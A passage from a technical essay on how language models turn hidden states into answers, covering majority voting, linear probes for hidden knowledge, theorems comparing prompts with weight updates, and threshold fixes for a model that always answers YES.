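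The averages still rose because voting can lower accuracy by at most 15 points on a question the model answers correctly 15 percent of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one it answers correctly 40 percent of the time if the wrong samples are spread across different answers.

Bahuguna's data also show that the votes differ because the traces differ and that very little of the variation comes from the last step, which fits the copying experiments. When a Qwen trace ended in an answer other than the most common one, the model still gave that answer's option letter a higher log-probability than its nearest rival, by a median of at least 20.4, or odds of roughly 700 million to one.

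Voting can't correct an error that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 random samples. On science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Different models mostly don't share these errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same consistent mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Asking a different model is therefore a better check than asking the same one again, though Ma and Zhang found that when the second model is stronger, using it alone works at least as well as combining the two.

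Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question. When at least 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from their position in the list. A preference for certain positions works much like the toy model's lean toward YES, and voting can't remove it if the order of options is fixed. Changing the order between samples should spread some of the resulting errors across different answers, but that changes the prompt as well as the number of votes.

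Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, for instance from 38 to 51 percent for the 8B model on MATH-500. But it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects on voting roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score, both with and without reasoning.

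Voting can add little when a model already answers most questions correctly. In Loo's *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98 to 99.6 percent on MATH-500 with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percent with 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test of multi-step factual questions. Flash-Lite declined slightly at high sample counts, but I wouldn't read much into that, because the test sets were small and Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised Qwen3-8B from 68 to 82 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, using 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens.

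### Weighting the votes

An obvious refinement is to give more weight to confident traces. Fu and colleagues replace the count for each answer with

$$V(a) = \sum_{t} C_t \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{answer}(t) = a),$$

where $C_t$ is a confidence score calculated from the token probabilities in trace $t$. The weights alone made little difference: with 512 traces, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 with a plain vote and 97.1 with a weighted one. Keeping only the tenth of the traces with the most confident endings raised the score to 99.9. But the same filter lowered the model's score on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9 to 88.9.

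Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none significantly beat the plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Althoubi didn't test filters like Fu's. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in 2022. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.1 percent when they weighted its traces by length-adjusted probability and 74.4 percent with the plain vote.

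Weighting or filtering votes changes how an answer is selected from the same sampled traces, but not how the model reads out its answers. Neither method can select an answer that none of the traces reached.

### Correct answers that almost never appear

Such answers can still be encoded in the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this with short factual questions. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Given a score $S$ for how well an answer fits a question $q$, and the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$,

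$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big(S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\big).$$

$K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so 1 means perfect knowledge. An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

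One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, "Volvo" 1.2 percent and "Volvo Buses" practically zero. Voting over sampled answers would therefore almost certainly have returned "BMW". The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of them, so $K$ was 0.375. A linear probe on the model's hidden states ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a $K$ of 1.

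The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. They trained the probe to judge from the hidden state whether a candidate answer was right, using separate questions that shared no people or things with the test questions. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap was 14 percent for Llama-3-8B, 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B, an average of 40 percent. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5 percent for Qwen3-32B.

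For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced it. An answer with probability $q$ appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one in 100,000, the answer has a 1 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, and even then it would get only one vote.

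The hand-added answers came from a database, so they may have differed in form from the model's own answers in ways that helped the probe in some cases. The ranking also shows only that the model's state favours the right answer once someone supplies it, and recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing one.

### Choosing with a probe instead

Gekhman and colleagues then used the probe to choose among the samples. These are the average accuracies for the three models:

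| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The vote barely beats greedy decoding, as expected for short answers with no reasoning trace. The probe gains 2.5 points, a relative improvement of 12 percent. It cannot correct many of the remaining errors because the right answer is not among the sampled answers.

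Voting selects the most frequent answer, even when it is wrong. A probe scores the hidden state behind each candidate, so it can select an answer that occurs once in 1,000 samples and correct some systematic errors. Tan and colleagues tested both kinds of signal on self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples. A measure of disagreement between samples separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86, though they did better on inconsistent errors.

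A probe trained on correctness labels is in effect a second read-out alongside the output head. Using one to select among sampled answers doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires training the probe, so the method is no longer just prompting and counting.

A trained verifier, a separate model that scores answers, can correct some wrong votes but can also overturn right ones. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on GSM8K problems that had both right and wrong answers among 32 samples. When right answers were in the minority, the verifier picked one 38 percent of the time. When they were in the majority, it picked one 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for voting.

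Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, tried to improve on the vote without correctness labels and found that reranking answers by hidden states often lowered accuracy. The vote over Qwen3-4B's answers was correct on 94.5 percent of GSM8K problems, and the correct answer was among the top two on 97.3 percent. Switching to the runner-up could therefore gain at most 2.8 points, and a rule that overturned three correct votes in every hundred problems would cancel that gain. Accuracy improved when the vote remained the default and was overturned only if new solutions by the same model clearly favoured the second answer.

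None of these selection rules can produce an answer that is missing from the samples, but reasoning before answering sometimes can, even for plain facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning gives models access to correct facts that are otherwise effectively unreachable, on questions that need no step-by-step working. They attribute this partly to the extra computation and partly to the model writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. If the model invents those related facts, the final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that in models trained to reason, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encodes but fails to recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of those it does not encode.

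## Can a prompt do the work of a weight update?

Voting chooses among answers that a model already gives, while a prompt changes the hidden states that produce them. Some theorems seem to show that prompts are as powerful as training, and others that they are weak. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the theorems differ in whether they let the question, the prompt or the model vary.

### Context as a temporary weight change

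The feed-forward block of a transformer layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Call this matrix $U$, to keep it apart from the output head $W$. The input comes from attention, so it depends on the earlier text. Suppose attention delivers a vector $a$ at the last token of a question when the question stands alone, and $a + \delta$ when some context precedes it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to $U$ would have the same effect as the context. The change $\Delta U$ has to satisfy

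$$(U + \Delta U)\,a = U(a + \delta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta U\, a = U\delta.$$

Many matrices do. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta U = \frac{(U\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $a$ confirms this, because $a^{\top}a$ cancels $\lVert a \rVert^2$ and leaves $U\delta$. The matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA correction.

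For example, let $U$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let attention deliver (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. Then $\delta$ is (0, 1) and

$$\Delta U = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The changed matrix turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), exactly as the context would. At another token, where attention outputs (4, 0) without the context, the same matrix gives (4, 2), but the context might have added something different there. So each token generally needs its own $\Delta U$.

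The proof requires the vector $a$ to be nonzero but doesn't depend on how attention works, so the theorem also covers recurrent layers and other mechanisms that bring earlier text into a state. Because real layers add to the existing vector, the full result also requires changing a bias vector at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues proved the result for a whole stack of blocks. They also checked it in a ten-layer transformer trained to continue examples of linear functions, where the run with context and the run with changed weights differed by about $10^{-6}$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to every token position and to the usual placement of normalisation in current models, and confirms that different positions have different updates. This result covers the generation of a single token, not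 a whole answer.

The model never carries out this update. Calculating $\Delta U$ requires running the model with the context, because $\delta$ is the difference the context makes. Without the context, $\delta$ is zero and only the original weights remain. Both changes are also inside the blocks, so the output head stays the same.

The algebra is so general that it provides little evidence about learning. Dherin and colleagues write the token-by-token updates as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitable loss. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence. On the linear functions, the implicit updates lowered the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer model, they also merged the updates for up to 100 queries into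 one fixed change. The more queries they used, the better this change reproduced the context's effect on new queries. This may not work as well for a language model, where the context may be a page of instructions and the queries have much less in common.

The theorem shows that every prompt corresponds to some collection of weight changes, one for each token, but it doesn't show that every weight change corresponds to a prompt.

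### What a prefix does to attention

Suppose we put one extra position in front of a question, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. In the attention formula, this only adds a term to the denominator. The new weight on position $t$ of the question is

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d}) + \sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})} = (1 - \alpha'_0)\,\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the old weight and $\alpha'_0$ is the weight on the prefix. If three words had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half of the attention, they now have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. If $o$ was the output of this attention head, the new output is

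$$o' = \alpha'_0\, v_0 + (1 - \alpha'_0)\, o.$$

The prefix therefore shrinks the old output and adds a vector that always points in the same direction. A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors.

This derivation comes from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023), which applies it to prefix-tuning, a method that freezes the weights and trains vectors placed before the text at every layer. Many prefixes match no text, but every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so a limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

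The limit holds exactly only in the first attention layer, where the question's own states are the same with and without the prefix. By the second layer, those states contain the vector the prefix added, so the relative attention can change. But the prefix still can't change the matrices that determine how well a query matches a key, whereas training can. In a related result, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset, with one token shared between two examples, that a single-layer transformer cannot memorise through prompt tuning.

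*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much this limit matters in practice. In its experiments, trained prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the prefixes still performed badly. This suggests that something other than fixed attention makes prefix-tuning perform badly. The experiments don't refute the derivation for one layer, because the paper's formula also mixes the old output with vectors from the prefix. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* has also softened its claim about prefix-tuning, from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in a workshop abstract to "potentially less expressive" in the revised conference paper.

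For chain-of-thought, the position of the text matters most. The derivation covers text that comes before the question, so the text's states cannot depend on the question. A reasoning trace comes after the question, so in the formula for $o'$ it would replace the fixed vector $v_0$ with one that the model has computed from that question. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether text after the question can do more than text before it.

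### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit in practice by training very small transformers. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0 percent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

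Another model was trained equally on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single trained vector, added as a prefix, raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98 percent. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention heads compute all the solutions in parallel and that the added vector makes the feed-forward block select one. This fits the internal states they plotted, which formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

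Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could sort a list in ascending order and then add one to each number with 93 percent accuracy, though it had never seen the two tasks combined. But a prefix reached only 1 percent on a task that replaces each number with how often it occurs in the list, turning 3, 0, 0, 1 into 1, 2, 2, 1. In a four-layer model, a rank-one LoRA update to the feed-forward matrices reached 92 percent accuracy on this task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values reached 0 percent.

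As in that last comparison, the weight change in the theorem of Dherin and colleagues is a rank-one correction to a feed-forward matrix. Training can use any column and row that lower the error. With a prompt, the column is $U\delta$, where $\delta$ must be a change that the existing attention layers can produce.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the same pattern with probability theory. An ideal model trained on many tasks starts with a prior over those tasks, and a prompt is evidence about which one it faces. Enough evidence can make the model nearly certain of one task it has seen, but can't raise the probability of a task whose prior probability is zero.

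One experiment used small networks trained on sequences of flips from coins with every possible bias. The goal was to adapt them to one coin that comes up heads 20 percent of the time. The best of all 64 possible six-flip prompts fell short because six flips are too little evidence. Even after one head and five tails, an ideal predictor still gives heads a 25 percent chance. A soft prompt of the same length, which consists of trained input vectors instead of tokens, was optimal.

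The harder target was a sequence produced by one of two coins, one with 20 percent heads and the other with 80. The ideal predictor starts at 50 percent and quickly moves towards one of the coins. After three heads in a row, the odds are already 64 to 1 for the 80 percent coin. But a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails makes the pretrained network predict as if the coin were fair, and a longer one only strengthens this effect. No prefix reached the optimum, even a soft one with 25 positions. In the transformer, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached it, but retraining only the output head did not.

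These networks were trained only on coin flips. A prompt to a language model can describe the two coins in a sentence, and if the model's training covered such descriptions, the task isn't new to it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what counts as new for a model trained on a large part of the internet's text. One of their results also fits badly with the idea that prompts only bring out existing skills. Soft prompts made a transformer with random, untrained weights, which had learned no skills, predict coin flips almost optimally, at least up to the sequence length used for tuning. But soft prompts are much more flexible than text, and the best text prompts had no comparable effect.

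### One fixed model and every computable function

The strongest result in favour of prompting is a theorem by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*. It shows that there is a single transformer, with fixed weights, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, so it can't list the answers.

The construction treats the prompt as a program. Each instruction moves along one of two tapes, writes a 0 or a 1, or jumps to another instruction depending on what is on the tape. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and records each step in its trace, which it later uses to reconstruct what the tapes contain. The system needs only 23 distinct tokens. A program that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs on the order of $t \log t$ tokens of trace. Without a trace, a transformer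 of this kind can't even compute parity. At the end, a procedure outside the network copies the result from between two marker tokens. Qiu and colleagues call this procedure "readout", but it doesn't use the output head or any other weights.

Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights by hand to make it an interpreter, like a processor that runs any program without new wiring. It attends only to the best match, whereas real models use a softmax, and it needs more numerical precision as the text grows. Like the theorems about chain-of-thought, this one shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training produces them. Boman (2026) adds in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a trained model's failures don't prove that the architecture is incapable.

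Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove limits for text prompts on transformers with ordinary softmax attention. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with low error if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the answers' length. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, because the question becomes a smaller part of the text. A prompt that is very long compared with the answer eventually leads to nearly the same output for all questions with the same length and last token, while a very short prompt has little influence on the later parts of a long answer. Prompts whose length stays proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

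Yu and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose earlier theorem is about a specially constructed model. Hard attention probably accounts for much of the difference, since it can pick out one token from a text of any length. The length that counts as "very long" also depends on the model. Current models regularly work with prompts of thousands of tokens and still give different answers to different questions.

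The number of possible prompts also limits what prompting can do. Petrov and colleagues consider a model that reads one token and answers with one token. With a vocabulary of three, there are 27 ways to assign answers to inputs, but a one-token prompt can select at most three of them. Longer prompts give more choices, but someone has to find the right one. Yu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a good enough prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Training isn't guaranteed to find a good solution quickly either, but it can follow a gradient through continuous weights, while a search over text has to jump between separate tokens.

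### What unchanged weights rule out

In the narrow sense of the read-out, the same last hidden state always gives the same token scores. Prompts can reach only scores of the form $W \cdot N(h)$. Because the state $h$ contains far fewer numbers than there are tokens to score, most combinations of scores are out of reach for any prompt. If two tokens had identical rows in $W$, no prompt could make the model score one above the other, though training could. For a single position, one can describe a prompt's effect as a rank-one change to $W$, using the same algebra that Dherin and colleagues use for $U$, but the resulting scores are still among those that the original $W$ can produce.

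A prompt might still correct a systematic error, but a fair test has to use one prompt, or one way of prompting, for a whole class of questions. Writing the answer to a single question in the prompt requires someone to know that answer already, whereas a weight update has to work on questions nobody has answered yet. The state changes of Mehrafarin and Konstas had the same weakness, because finding them required the answer key.

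One prompt can do the work of a weight update for the read-out in the broad sense. In the toy model from the beginning, lowering the habit coordinate by 2 on every question corrected the answers when the direction for YES over NO was (0.1, 1). A fixed prefix can do this. If the model's states, (1, 2) for a valid conclusion and (−1, 2) for an invalid one, are outputs of an attention head, then a prefix with the value (0, −2) that takes half of the attention turns them into (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The margins are then 0.05 and −0.05, so both answers are right. The prefix adds the same vector for every question, which is enough to correct a threshold offset. Whether worked examples in a real prompt have this effect would have to be measured.

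With the direction (0, 1), the output head ignores the verdict, and the same prefix gives both conclusions a margin of exactly 0. A different prefix can still help if the queries at the answer position already differ between valid and invalid conclusions. Suppose a prefix with the value (0, −4) gets 20 percent of the attention after a valid conclusion and 60 percent after an invalid one. The margins become

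$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-4) = -1.6.$$

The model now answers both correctly, with every weight unchanged. But the prefix worked only because the queries already differed. If the queries were the same, no fixed prefix could separate the two conclusions at this layer. A trace that states the verdict could still separate them, as in the original example.

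## How can one tell whether an answer is hidden, badly thresholded or absent?

Whether a prompt can correct a wrong answer depends on what the hidden state contains and how much of it reaches the logits. The toy model has only two coordinates, so anyone can look up both. In a real model, researchers have to measure them, and most start by comparing the model's answers with a probe's.

### Two probes on one hidden state

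Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, made this comparison on eleven benchmarks. They took the hidden state just before the answer and trained two linear probes on it. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Here are some of the results, with the accuracy of the model's own answers first and that of the knowledge probe second, in percent:

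| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8 → 80.1 | 56.7 → 76.3 |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ-Age) | 83.2 → 92.5 | 59.9 → 89.1 |
| Algorithmic reasoning (BBH) | 51.0 → 55.4 | 45.1 → 50.7 |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 59.9 → 62.5 | 58.6 → 62.0 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | 65.2 → 65.4 | 54.7 → 54.9 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.9 → 90.9 | 85.0 → 85.2 |

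The probe gains about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a few points on reasoning, and almost nothing on most tests of knowledge. Where it gains nothing, there is no evidence that the model's state contains a correct answer the model fails to give, at least not one that a linear probe can find.

The large gains are harder to interpret. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Llama chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. Part of what the probe learned from its labelled examples may be how often this kind of option is right. That would be closer to correcting a threshold than to finding hidden knowledge.

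Park and colleagues also measured how far apart the two signals are. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a small subspace of the hidden state. The angle between the two subspaces is 0 degrees if they coincide and 90 if they have no direction in common. It was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in the later ones, which is about the angle between two random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, wider angles correlated with larger gaps in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.98). The correlation in Qwen was 0.62, which could be chance with only eight benchmarks.

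Their correction, KAPPA, edits the hidden state while the model runs. Let $s_K$ and $s_P$ be the scores that the knowledge probe and the prediction probe give the options, and let $W_P$ be the matrix of the prediction probe's weights. The edited state is

$$h' = h + W_P\,(W_P^{\top} W_P)^{-1}(s_K - s_P).$$

Multiplying the added term by $W_P^{\top}$ gives $s_K - s_P$, so after the edit the prediction probe gives the same scores that the knowledge probe gave before it. This edit is the smallest change to the state that does this.

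Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, most of the way to the probe's 76.3. Qwen's rose from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, only a quarter of the way to its probe's accuracy. The edit mostly did not raise the right option's logit directly, because its directions were still 65 to 70 degrees away from the output head's rows for the answer symbols. The later layers turned the edited state into an answer, so at least in Llama, they work well enough on many of these questions once they get a different state.

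KAPPA leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it needs probes trained on labelled questions, and probes trained on one benchmark often helped little on another. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy only from 41.7 to 44.2 percent. In *InnerThoughts*, Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small separate network on the hidden states of all layers. On hard benchmarks, it did considerably better than the model's own answers, and sometimes about as well as fine-tuning. The more such a network learns from labels, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the model had already computed.

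### Numbers in two notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mixed-notation questions, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time, although they made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question was right 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the time.

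Some of the errors had little to do with numbers. The prompt contained one worked example, and Llama-2-7B always chose whichever position held the right answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, the model switched to the other position. With up to five examples, in which the right answer alternated between the positions, this bias disappeared in three of the models and accuracy rose in all of them. Even then, the small models' accuracy was close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7 percent.

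Fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons did more, raising average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, and to 94.8 percent when the training also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could decode the comparison. Mistral-7B rose from 50.0 to 95.7 percent, and to 99.3 percent with the extra objective, though Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with that objective than without it. The researchers applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer and left the output head unchanged, so the original head could express the comparison once the hidden states changed.

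The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Yuchi and colleagues ran their probes on a prompt without an example but tested the models' answers on a prompt with one, and the example clearly contributed to Llama-2's difficulty. A linear probe can also make the comparison itself. If a state contains the logarithms of both numbers along two directions, their difference is a linear function of the state, so a probe could compare the numbers even if the model never had. However, in four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the two decoded sizes. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these models probably do compare the numbers internally, but they acknowledge that they didn't study how the models use the comparison.

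This experiment leaves out the step between the probe and the answer. A model that always picks the second number might still give the first number a higher logit relative to the second when the first is larger. A better threshold would fix the model's answers if the logits shift this way, but not otherwise.

### The model that always says YES

Villuri and colleagues measured that step with 1,200 questions built from 30 patterns of proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. Every argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion altered in a single point of meaning, usually by negation. Qwen3-0.6B answers YES to all 1,200.

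For each question, the researchers recorded the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO. They also trained a linear probe on hidden states and always tested it on a proof pattern absent from its training data. They scored both by AUC, here the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. The AUC was 0.964 for the probe and 0.887 for the margin, so the model's output scores already ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones nearly nine times out of ten.

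None of this changed the answers, because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The 1,200 real questions behaved like the first version of the toy model, where the margins were 2.1 and 1.9.

The remaining gap, from 0.887 to 0.964, is what the output head's direction misses, and it nearly vanishes in larger models. In Qwen3-4B the margin reached 0.979 and the probe 0.989, and the results for Qwen3-8B were almost the same. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That seems right for yes/no verification in these models, but Gekhman and colleagues found a much larger gap on open factual questions.

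### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues turn these measurements into a test for models whose answers carry no information:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Misalignment | Near guessing | Ranks well | Only with access to hidden states |
| Absence | Near guessing | Near guessing | None |

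In the toy model, the direction (0.1, 1) gives miscalibration and (0, 1) gives misalignment. The answer would be absent from a model whose verdict coordinate is the same for valid and invalid conclusions.

To check that the test can also detect when an answer is absent, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other walks, so no position looked more plausible than another. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On walks of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, both close to the 0.5 expected if the answer were absent. On walks of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, so the model had apparently worked out some of the endpoints, but little of that information showed up in the margin.

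The predictions in the last two rows understate what prompts can do. They hold for the hidden state the model has already produced, but the model produces new ones as it writes a trace. Xu and colleagues found no early answer to Parity in the hidden states, so the answer was absent at that point, and chain-of-thought then let the model compute it by counting in writing.

A prompt may get around misalignment. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models lines such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and "KEY2 = [banana]", separated by long stretches of filler, and asked for the value of KEY1. The values came from a set of about 50 common words. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. When it did, a probe on the last layer's state recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Only the final normalisation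 and the output head come after that layer, so the fault seems to lie in the read-out in the narrow sense. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got 0 of 400 questions right. When the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right with the same output head.

This repair used the answer key, since the repeated line contained the value. The model could do the same without the key by finding the assignment and copying it into its trace, but Karim and colleagues didn't test that. The probe's accuracy had fallen to 39 percent at 512 tokens, so at 1,024 tokens the repeated line may have supplied a value that no longer reached the last position.

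### One number or four examples

For Qwen3-0.6B the diagnosis is miscalibration, which predicts that a single number should repair most of the damage. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off from 0 to a value $\tau$, which they fitted on 29 patterns of proof and tested on the thirtieth, for each pattern in turn. Its value was about 2.93 every time. They also tried two repairs that work through the text alone:

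| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 50.0% |
| One fitted threshold | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Extended reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens | 90.2% |
| For comparison: probe on the original states | 89.8% |

The threshold can be set without labelled data. Setting it at the median margin, so that half of the answers are YES, also gave 81.0 percent. This requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, which a test designer knows but a user normally doesn't. Estimating the model's bias from prompts that replace the argument with placeholder text, an established correction for other tasks, reached only 55.9 percent.

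The threshold and the worked examples match because the examples mainly moved the margins down until zero fell in the middle. The researchers measured the margins of the same questions with and without the examples. The average margin was 4.64 standard deviations above zero without them and 0.01 above with them. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples taught the model very little about telling valid from invalid conclusions.

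Accuracy rose by 31 points with every weight unchanged, which is direct evidence that a prompt can repair a faulty read-out in the broad sense. The shift is also roughly what a fixed prefix produces when it adds the same vector to every question's state. It wasn't perfectly uniform, since the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79, meaning some questions changed rank.

Extended reasoning was more accurate than any threshold on the direct answers could be. The model may have worked out the verdict afresh while reasoning, or reasoning may have brought out the verdict that the probe had already found. Villuri and colleagues don't establish which happened. Reasoning and the probe scored within half a percentage point of each other, but this doesn't settle the matter, because both could reach 90 percent by getting different questions right.

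Shifts in the threshold also explain much of why small changes in wording matter so much. The researchers tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations it was at chance. Some such relation is inevitable, since a badly placed threshold must lower accuracy. The more informative result is that the ranking stayed fairly stable while the threshold moved. Applying a one-number correction to each combination reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2.

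A threshold fitted for one wording may therefore not suit another. It still gave 77 to 83 percent on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63 to 75 percent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

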